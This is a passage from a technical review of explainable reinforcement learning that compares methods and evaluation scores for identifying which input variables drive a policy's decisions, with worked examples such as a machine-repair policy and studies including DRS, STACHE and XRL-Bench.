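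*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that matching actions explains the neural network but not the agent, whose purpose is to collect rewards. A car may avoid a collision by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, with the same behaviour and reward in both cases. A method that has to reproduce the exact figure may highlight details that matter only to the difference of 0.03. Conversely, one agent may move right to catch a ball and another may move right to avoid a different ball. Action matching would give both the same explanation because their actions are identical.

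As an alternative, they trained a second network to hide as much of the image as possible while the policy, seeing only what remained, still earned the same reward. The reward provides no gradient, so they trained this network by reinforcement learning too.

In a driving simulator called Duckietown, action matching highlighted all three lines on the road. Reward matching usually highlighted only the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues then erased the lines one at a time:

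- Without the yellow centre line, the policy's return was about the same.
- Without the left line, it fell slightly.
- Without the right line, it fell sharply.

When they trained a new policy on roads with no yellow line, action matching still highlighted the line. A version of their own method that matched actions instead of rewards also highlighted it, so the training algorithm was not the cause.

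These results establish that the yellow line matters little to the return, but not that it is "redundant" as an explanation. Yang and colleagues themselves found that attention to yellow lines helped reproduce the policy's actions, which suggests that the policy's steering responds to them. If it does, a list of what the decisions depend on should include the yellow line. The retrained policy is better evidence of an error, but networks can respond to patterns absent from training, so this evidence is conclusive only if that policy ignores the line.

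Suppose slowing a vibrating machine earns the same reward as repairing it. Reward matching would then drop the stock level, P, from the explanation, because it never changes the reward. A manager who cares only about output might accept that, but a technician who asks why the machine is running slowly needs to know that the part was out of stock.

The dispute is largely about what to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek treat behaviour and outcome as separate things to explain, which allows for both, and Yang and colleagues concede that features found by matching actions help users predict what the agent will do. Action agreement is the right primary score for how faithfully an explanation accounts for decisions. Loss of return is better for finding which inputs the system needs in order to work.

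Later work has made it clearer that one score can't stand in for the other. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, a study from the telecoms company Ericsson, measured both. Their system answers questions such as "When will you uptilt?" with a list of conditions, for example that interference is below medium and throughput is low. They convert the text into rules, which allows them to score it in several ways:

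- coverage, reported as the share of recorded states that match no condition;
- accuracy, the action agreement between the rules and the policy;
- recall and F1, which reveal whether the rules miss particular actions;
- return, when the rules control the system in place of the policy.

One policy adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. The table compares four sets of rules for it, including one from an older method called APE. "Levels" is the number of categories, such as low and high, into which the system divides each input.

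| Rules | Accuracy | F1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six levels, tuned for F1 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 10.10 |
| Six levels | 78.9% | 69.5% | 9.94 |
| APE, two levels | 72.0% | 60.2% | 10.54 |
| Two levels, tuned to avoid duplicates | 70.4% | 59.3% | 10.88 |
| Original policy | – | – | 11.08 |

The rules that copied the policy worst earned the most. In MountainCar, rules with two levels per input again earned more than rules with six, although their recall was 62.7% compared with 91.1%. In CartPole, by contrast, even rules with about 73% accuracy earned, on average, only 17% of the highest return. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states, which barely affect an average over all states.

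Terra and colleagues' system summarises groups of similar states and can leave out the least common ones. Summaries of the most common 70% had an average F1 of 54.4%, compared with 42.6% for summaries of everything. They infer that the rare cases are mostly outliers. But a variable stays in a condition only if it has the same level throughout the group, so including rare cases also makes the conditions vaguer, which could explain the drop. Tuning the summary for F1 would favour leaving out a state like the machine with no spare part, which is a problem for anyone who cares about rare states.

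### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven attribution methods on four tasks with numerical inputs. They used two pairs of scores. AIM replaces the top-ranked inputs with zeros and measures how often the action stays the same, so lower is better. AUM does this to the bottom-ranked inputs, and higher is better. PGI and PGU add a little random noise to the top-ranked or bottom-ranked inputs and measure the average change in the network's output:

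PGI = E|f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has noise on the top-ranked inputs

A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. These are the results for four of the methods in CartPole:

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
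| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP ranks first of the seven methods on AIM and AUM but second to last on PGI. LIME ranks last on AIM but scores close to the best methods on PGI. Across the four tasks, TabularSHAP scored best in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM, but in only one of the eight on PGI and PGU.

TabularSHAP explains a tree-based classifier trained to imitate the policy, while the gradient methods explain the policy network. This difference probably accounts for much of the pattern. The classifier learns which action the policy picks, which is what AIM and AUM test, but not how the network's numerical output responds to small changes in the input. Xiong and colleagues instead blame the noise-based scores, which they consider imprecise. They also invented TabularSHAP, so readers may want stronger evidence before discounting the scores on which it does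 badly. AIM and AUM also have a weakness, because they replace inputs with zeros, which in CartPole describe a motionless cart with an upright pole.

The Flappy Bird results show why a baseline matters. The policy does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven methods, AIM was higher than AUM, meaning that masking the "important" inputs preserved the action more often than masking the "unimportant" ones. A random ranking would give equal scores on average, so by this comparison the six did worse than chance. Only TabularSHAP had a lower AIM (0.331) than AUM (0.566).

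TabularSHAP also helped engineers find a bug in a fighting game. Bots kept attacking twice before a special move that should have followed the first attack. The explanation ranked the move's unavailability as the most influential input, and engineers traced this to a bug that misreported whether the bot was on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the proper combination. This is better evidence that this one variable mattered than any average score, because changing it changed the behaviour.

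Scores for image-based policies conflict in similar ways. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisionMask, a network that learns to mark the pixels that led to each action, and compared it with five other methods in six environments. In the next table, accuracy is the share of frames in which the policy chooses the same action from the marked pixels alone as from the full frame, so it is a form of sufficiency.

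| Method | Mario: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Seaquest: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 20.4% | 67.6% | 99.6% | 6.4% | 34.3% |
| RISE | 80.5% | 18.9% | 38.0% | 92.0% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
| LIME | 78.7% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 90.1% | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 55.6% | 21.4% | 44.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% |

VisionMask did best on all three scores in every game except Mario, where RISE had the better deletion score. RISE's maps mark almost the whole picture, so nobody could make a short explanation from them. A researcher who reported only deletion would still have picked RISE for Mario. In Seaquest, SARFA scored much better than LIME on deletion but much worse on accuracy and insertion. The pixels SARFA marks seem necessary for the action but far from enough to produce it.

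RISE's lead in Mario is also smaller than the effect of changing what fills the removed pixels. When Zuo and colleagues used black instead of the game's background, VisionMask's deletion score improved from 20.4% to 16.8%, but its insertion score worsened from 67.5% to 51.7%. Deletion scores are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different fill values. VisionMask also has an advantage on accuracy because it is trained to produce masks that preserve the action, although the reported scores are for frames held out of training.

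Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. Like ADESSE's satisfaction ratings, this measures plausibility. *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls for tests based on what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it. Zuo and colleagues could have hidden the action in each of the nine decisions and asked participants to predict it with and without the map.

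## Choosing variables by their effect on decisions

A low score shows that a list such as "vibration and temperature" is inadequate, but not which variables should replace it. Accuracy-based cut-offs can't identify the replacements either, because they choose variables that preserve the classifier's predictions. Several methods instead choose variables by how changing them affects the policy's actions or return, an idea older than LIME and SHAP.

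### One relevant variable

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues built software for training power-plant operators. It recommended actions for stabilising the water level in a steam drum and had to explain each one. The state had four variables: drum pressure, steam flow, feed-water flow and power generation. An expert's explanations always started from the variable that mattered most at that moment. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008) proposed two rules for finding that variable automatically. Factored Markov decision processes are decision problems described by separate variables, here with known rewards and transition probabilities.

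Both rules change one variable X, hold the others fixed, and compare the resulting states s′ with the current state s:

relevance by utility = max V(s′) − min V(s′)

relevance by policy = number of states s′ where π*(s′) ≠ π*(s)

V is the expected return and π* is the optimal policy. For a vibrating machine with a part in stock, the policy rule gives vibration and part availability a relevance of 1 each, and temperature and L a relevance of 0. These values are correct, but they don't single out one variable. The utility rule could pick temperature if hot machines earn less regardless of what the policy does. In the terms of *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the utility rule explains a prediction of the return, not the policy's behaviour.

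Across 30 power-plant states, the chosen variables generally agreed with the expert's. Elizalde and colleagues preferred the utility rule because its results were more specific. Another of their papers, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, used the policy rule only to break ties, and the chosen variables matched the expert's in all ten cases. Agreement with an expert is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

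### Enough reasons to prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, didn't want to restrict an explanation to one variable. They write the expected return of the best action as a sum over outcomes that carry a reward:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(c) · r(c)

Here λ(c) is how often outcome c is expected to occur, and r(c) is its reward. The explanation keeps the fewest terms needed to prove that the action is best. Their total must exceed the return from every other action, even if each omitted outcome earns the lowest possible reward.

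Suppose a repair has an expected return of 10, made up of 6 for avoiding a breakdown, 3 for meeting the day's output and 1 for saving energy. The lowest possible reward for each is zero. If the next-best action has an expected return of 5, the first term is enough to justify the repair. If that return is 8, the explanation needs the first two terms.

Explanations were also short in practice. For a system that advises students on courses, an explanation could include up to four terms, but one was enough for 134 of 182 starting states and two were enough for the rest. For a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands, an explanation could include up to 19 terms but never needed more than six. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

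The user study was less conclusive. Thirty-seven students rated three generated explanations each, and in 65 of the 111 cases they could understand the explanation without further information. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of them.

Unlike the relevant-variable method, this method guarantees that the action is optimal in the model. But its explanations refer to outcomes such as "six courses completed", so they don't identify the inputs that the policy responds to. It also can't justify an action that isn't optimal, although people often want a policy's mistakes explained.

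### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose the variables before training the final policy. Their variables are concepts, yes/no statements about the state that a person can understand, such as "the paddle is above the centre". One model determines which statements are true, and the policy chooses an action from those answers alone. Designers usually pick the concepts by hand and retrain the policy many times to refine the selection.

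A concept is relevant to a decision if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. To measure how serious a confusion would be, Raman and colleagues use the Q-values of a policy already trained on the full state:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

For a set of concepts c, the abstraction error ε(c) is the largest D between two states that have the same values for every concept in the set. A result from earlier work on grouping states then limits the loss of return:

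V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε(c) / (1 − γ)²

V* is the return of the best policy that uses the full state, and V_c is the return of the best policy that uses only the selected concepts. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 times ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005.

The selection method, called DRS, works as follows:

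1. Run the trained policy, record the states it visits, and group those that match on every candidate concept.
2. Estimate the Q-values and calculate D for each pair of groups.
3. Choose at most k concepts so that the total D over pairs they cannot tell apart is as small as possible.
4. Require the chosen concepts to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions.
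5. Train a new policy on the chosen concepts.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but the selection took under ten minutes in every test. The video game Pong had 228 candidate concepts, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 distinct combinations of them.

Raman and colleagues proved that DRS finds the smallest possible ε, but only for a version with ρ = 0 and an extra constraint that makes it separate pairs in decreasing order of D. Their experiments used ρ = 0.75 and dropped the constraint, which had lowered performance in CartPole. The tested version minimises the total confusion instead of the worst confusion. The bound still applies to the set it chooses, but ε may be larger than necessary.

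Even the version with the guarantee can choose the wrong variable. Suppose heat lowers the return from every action by 5, and not having the part in stock lowers the return from a repair by 3. Vibration has a larger effect than either, and load has a smaller one. For a vibrating machine, a repair is worth 2 more than a slowdown with the part and 1 less without it. If DRS can keep two variables, it keeps vibration and temperature, because confusing hot machines with cool ones gives a D of 5, while confusing the stock levels gives 3. But the best action depends on stock, not temperature. Vibration and temperature separate 90% of the pairs of states with different actions, so they meet the 75% requirement. If the requirement were above 90%, DRS would have to choose vibration and stock.

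### What the experiments found

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three other ways of choosing concepts: picking them at random, picking those whose truth varies most between states, and greedily picking those that best account for the Q-values. Each method could keep a quarter of the candidates. When the policy received the true value of every chosen concept, DRS earned 159% more reward than the best alternative in CartPole, 28% more in a grid world with a locked door and 5% more in the game Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When a network had to recognise the concepts from images, DRS or a variant that allows for recognition errors either earned the most reward of any method or came close to the maximum possible in each of the four tasks.

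In the grid world, DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the greedy and variation-based methods left out. This may explain why DRS helps, since an agent can't decide whether to turn or move forward without knowing which way it is facing.

Better concepts also made human corrections more useful. In one test, when a simulated user corrected a random half of the selected concepts, DRS had the highest reward in all four tasks, but its lead ranged from 87% in the grid world to 0.5% in Boxing.

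The only healthcare test uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, although the abstract mentions "real-world healthcare environments". The policy chooses an insulin dose every five simulated minutes. Its concepts come from six measurements, including blood glucose, its recent trend and the insulin still active in the body. The main text reports a 44% gain over the best alternative, while the appendix reports 24% with three concepts and 131% with ten. The main text uses a quarter of the candidate concepts, which appears to mean ten, and the paper doesn't explain why its 44% differs from the appendix's 131%.

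These percentages also depend on an arbitrary scale. Raman and colleagues rescaled the glucose rewards so that −20 became 0 and 40 became 100, limits they based on the policies' results. A lower zero point would have made the same gain a smaller percentage. The result is encouraging for simulated dosing, but the evaluation included no patient records or judgement from doctors.

DRS selects inputs for building a new policy, not for explaining an existing one. The original policy supplied only the Q-values and actions, and it may use many variables that DRS did not select. Measuring how often the two policies choose the same action would help show whether the selected variables also describe the original policy, but Raman and colleagues report rewards instead.

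### Nine sensors instead of 37

Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the input list of a policy that already existed. The policy controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a simulated office with several zones, and receives 37 inputs. Stieger had no access to the simulator and couldn't retrain the policy, so the test used recorded data:

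1. Rank the policy's inputs by integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline value to the actual one.
2. Keep the nine most important sensors.
3. Fix every other input at its long-run average and run the unchanged policy on the recorded states.
4. Compare its outputs with the original ones over the final year.

The five highest-ranked inputs were all carbon dioxide levels, probably because they show whether rooms are occupied. Keeping nine of the 37 inputs cut their number by 76%. Stieger also trained decision trees to imitate the policy using all 37 inputs. The table gives the average difference between each tree and the original policy.

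| Output | Policy with nine sensors | Trees with all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature setting | 0.75 °C | 0.78 °C |
| Relative humidity setting | 3.43 points | 3.88 points |
| Share of fresh air | 4 points | 12 points |
| Same control strategy | 97% | 90% |

The nine-sensor policy was closer to the original on every average. But its temperature settings were further off than the tree's in three of the four zones. In one of these, they were off by 1.23 °C, compared with 0.45 °C for the tree.

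The test is stronger for withholding the unlisted inputs together, not one at a time. Using averages is also less of a problem here than usual because it reproduces the intended use, in which the building's owner removes the sensors and the policy could receive these same averages.

However, Stieger couldn't measure comfort or energy use. The states were also recorded while the original policy controlled the building, and a controller with slightly different settings would gradually create different conditions. The thesis gives no results for nine randomly chosen sensors. It also doesn't report how often the policy uses its most common strategy, and 97% agreement would be unremarkable if the policy used one strategy 95% of the time.

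Stieger's tests on simpler tasks are a good reason not to rely on a ranking alone. In CartPole, the gradient method ranked the pole's angle last, and DQN agents trained without it failed. An imitation tree ranked the cart's position last, and agents trained without it did as well as the originals. In LunarLander, the gradient ranking worked better than the tree's. Across both tasks, agents solved 58.2% of episodes with inputs chosen by the gradient ranking, 45.4% with the tree's and 67.8% with a sum of the two. The combined ranking may be a better default, though two small tasks are limited evidence.

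### The region where an action stays the same

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain one decision at a time by running the policy on altered states. The method has no imitator that could differ from the policy. It requires a deterministic policy and variables with separate values, such as grid positions or categories:

1. Start from the state whose action needs explaining.
2. Run the policy in every neighbouring state, meaning one that differs by a single step in one variable. A step is one unit for a number or any change of category.
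3. If the action is the same, add the neighbour to the region and continue from there. If it is different, record the neighbour as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
4. When no states remain, report the region and the counterfactuals closest to the starting state.

For example, the policy repairs a machine that is hot, vibrating and under a light load, with a part in stock. The region contains four states, one for each combination of temperature and load. The smallest change that alters the action is either stopping the vibration or removing the part, so the list is "vibration and stock". For a still machine, the region contains all eight still states, and only a change in vibration alters the action, so the list is "vibration".

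An engineer can also use the region to find a sufficient list, a set of variables whose current values determine the action whatever values the others take. This list can differ from the list of variables in the smallest change that alters the action. The machine that stops if either of two sensors reads 1 is an example. When both read 1, the smallest change that keeps it running switches both, but either one alone is a sufficient list.

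Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a taxi task with 500 states. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the trained policy picked the passenger up, and the region contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. "Taxi position and passenger location" is therefore a reasonable list. But the task has four destinations, and the one missing from the region is presumably the passenger's own location, where there would be no trip to make. Whether destination belongs on the list depends on whether that state counts.

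In another state, the trained policy drove south, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove the wrong way and would have changed its action after any single step, so its region contained only the starting state. A good policy can also have small regions, since a pickup should happen only in very specific conditions.

As with removing inputs, altering them may produce states that the agent could never reach in practice. Saulières describes RACCER, a method from the researchers who developed ReCCoVER, which avoids this problem by looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would probably choose the action the user wanted. The smallest change that STACHE reports may also depend on the units used. If one engineer records temperature in degrees and another in tenths of a degree, the same change is numerically ten times as large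 for the second.

### What exact search costs

Exact search visits every state in the region and on its edge. With n yes/no variables, there are up to 2ⁿ states, the same exponential growth that makes exact Shapley values hard to compute. With ten levels per variable, 47 variables have 10⁴⁷ combinations.

A faster version of STACHE stops once it has found all the counterfactuals at the smallest distance. The number of states it must check depends on that distance. For 47 yes/no variables, it checks at most 48 states if changing one variable is enough to change the action, 1,129 for two variables and 17,344 for three. If the action changes only after ten variables change, it may check more than five billion. Because this version doesn't map the full region, it can't establish that a list is sufficient.

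Researchers in formal verification avoid listing states by using a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with every variable and removes one whenever the verifier confirms that the rest still determine the output. The final list contains no unnecessary variables, but a shorter list may exist. Suppose that a machine stops if A is true or if B and C are both true, and that all three are currently true. If the procedure removes A first, it ends with B and C, although A alone would be enough.

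Finding the shortest list is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete even if the omitted inputs have fixed replacement values. It is harder still if the output must stay the same for every value the omitted inputs could take. Even getting reasonably close to the shortest length is hard in general. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) extends provable explanations to sequences of decisions, including those of reinforcement-learning agents.

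### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Guarantee | What the list covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant variable | Returns and optimal actions in nearby states | Solving the decision problem | None that the variable affects the action | One state |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | Full model of transitions and rewards | Predicting how often each outcome occurs | The action is optimal in the model | One state, by outcomes |
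| DRS | Recorded episodes, Q-values and candidate concepts | Selecting concepts and training a new policy | Smallest ε, but not in the tested version | A whole new policy |
| Stieger's sensor reduction | Gradients and recorded states | Low, with no retraining | None, only measured differences | A whole existing policy |
| STACHE, exact | Ability to run the policy on any state | Up to every possible state | Exact region and smallest changes | One state |

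To explain one surprising decision, the faster version of STACHE is the best place to start if the variables have few values, because it needs little access and works on the policy itself. DRS is better for a policy that someone is about to build, preferably with a check on which pairs of states it confuses. If the policy already exists and the aim is to remove sensors, Stieger's test is the most direct, but it should also include a trial in the simulator or the building.

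### What a published list should disclose

Readers need more than the variables' names to judge how well a list explains the policy. Five further facts would be enough, and most take only a line each. The table gives them for the machine's original list, "vibration and temperature", and for Stieger's nine sensors.

| Item | Machine's list | Stieger's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranked | The fault classifier | The policy |
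| Cut | 90% of SHAP attribution | Nine inputs, with no reason given for the number |
| Removal test | Unlisted variables redrawn at random | Unlisted inputs fixed at their averages |
| Score and baseline | 75% of actions unchanged, compared with 65% for an average pair | 97% the same strategy, with no baseline |
| Omitted variables with the largest effect | Stock, which changes 25% of actions when redrawn | Not reported |

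Authors should also name the attribution method when they report the cut, and give the replacement values and range of states when they report the removal test. If some actions are rare, they should also break the score down by action.

To find the omitted variables with the largest effect, researchers can withhold each one in turn and count how many actions change, then withhold all of them together.
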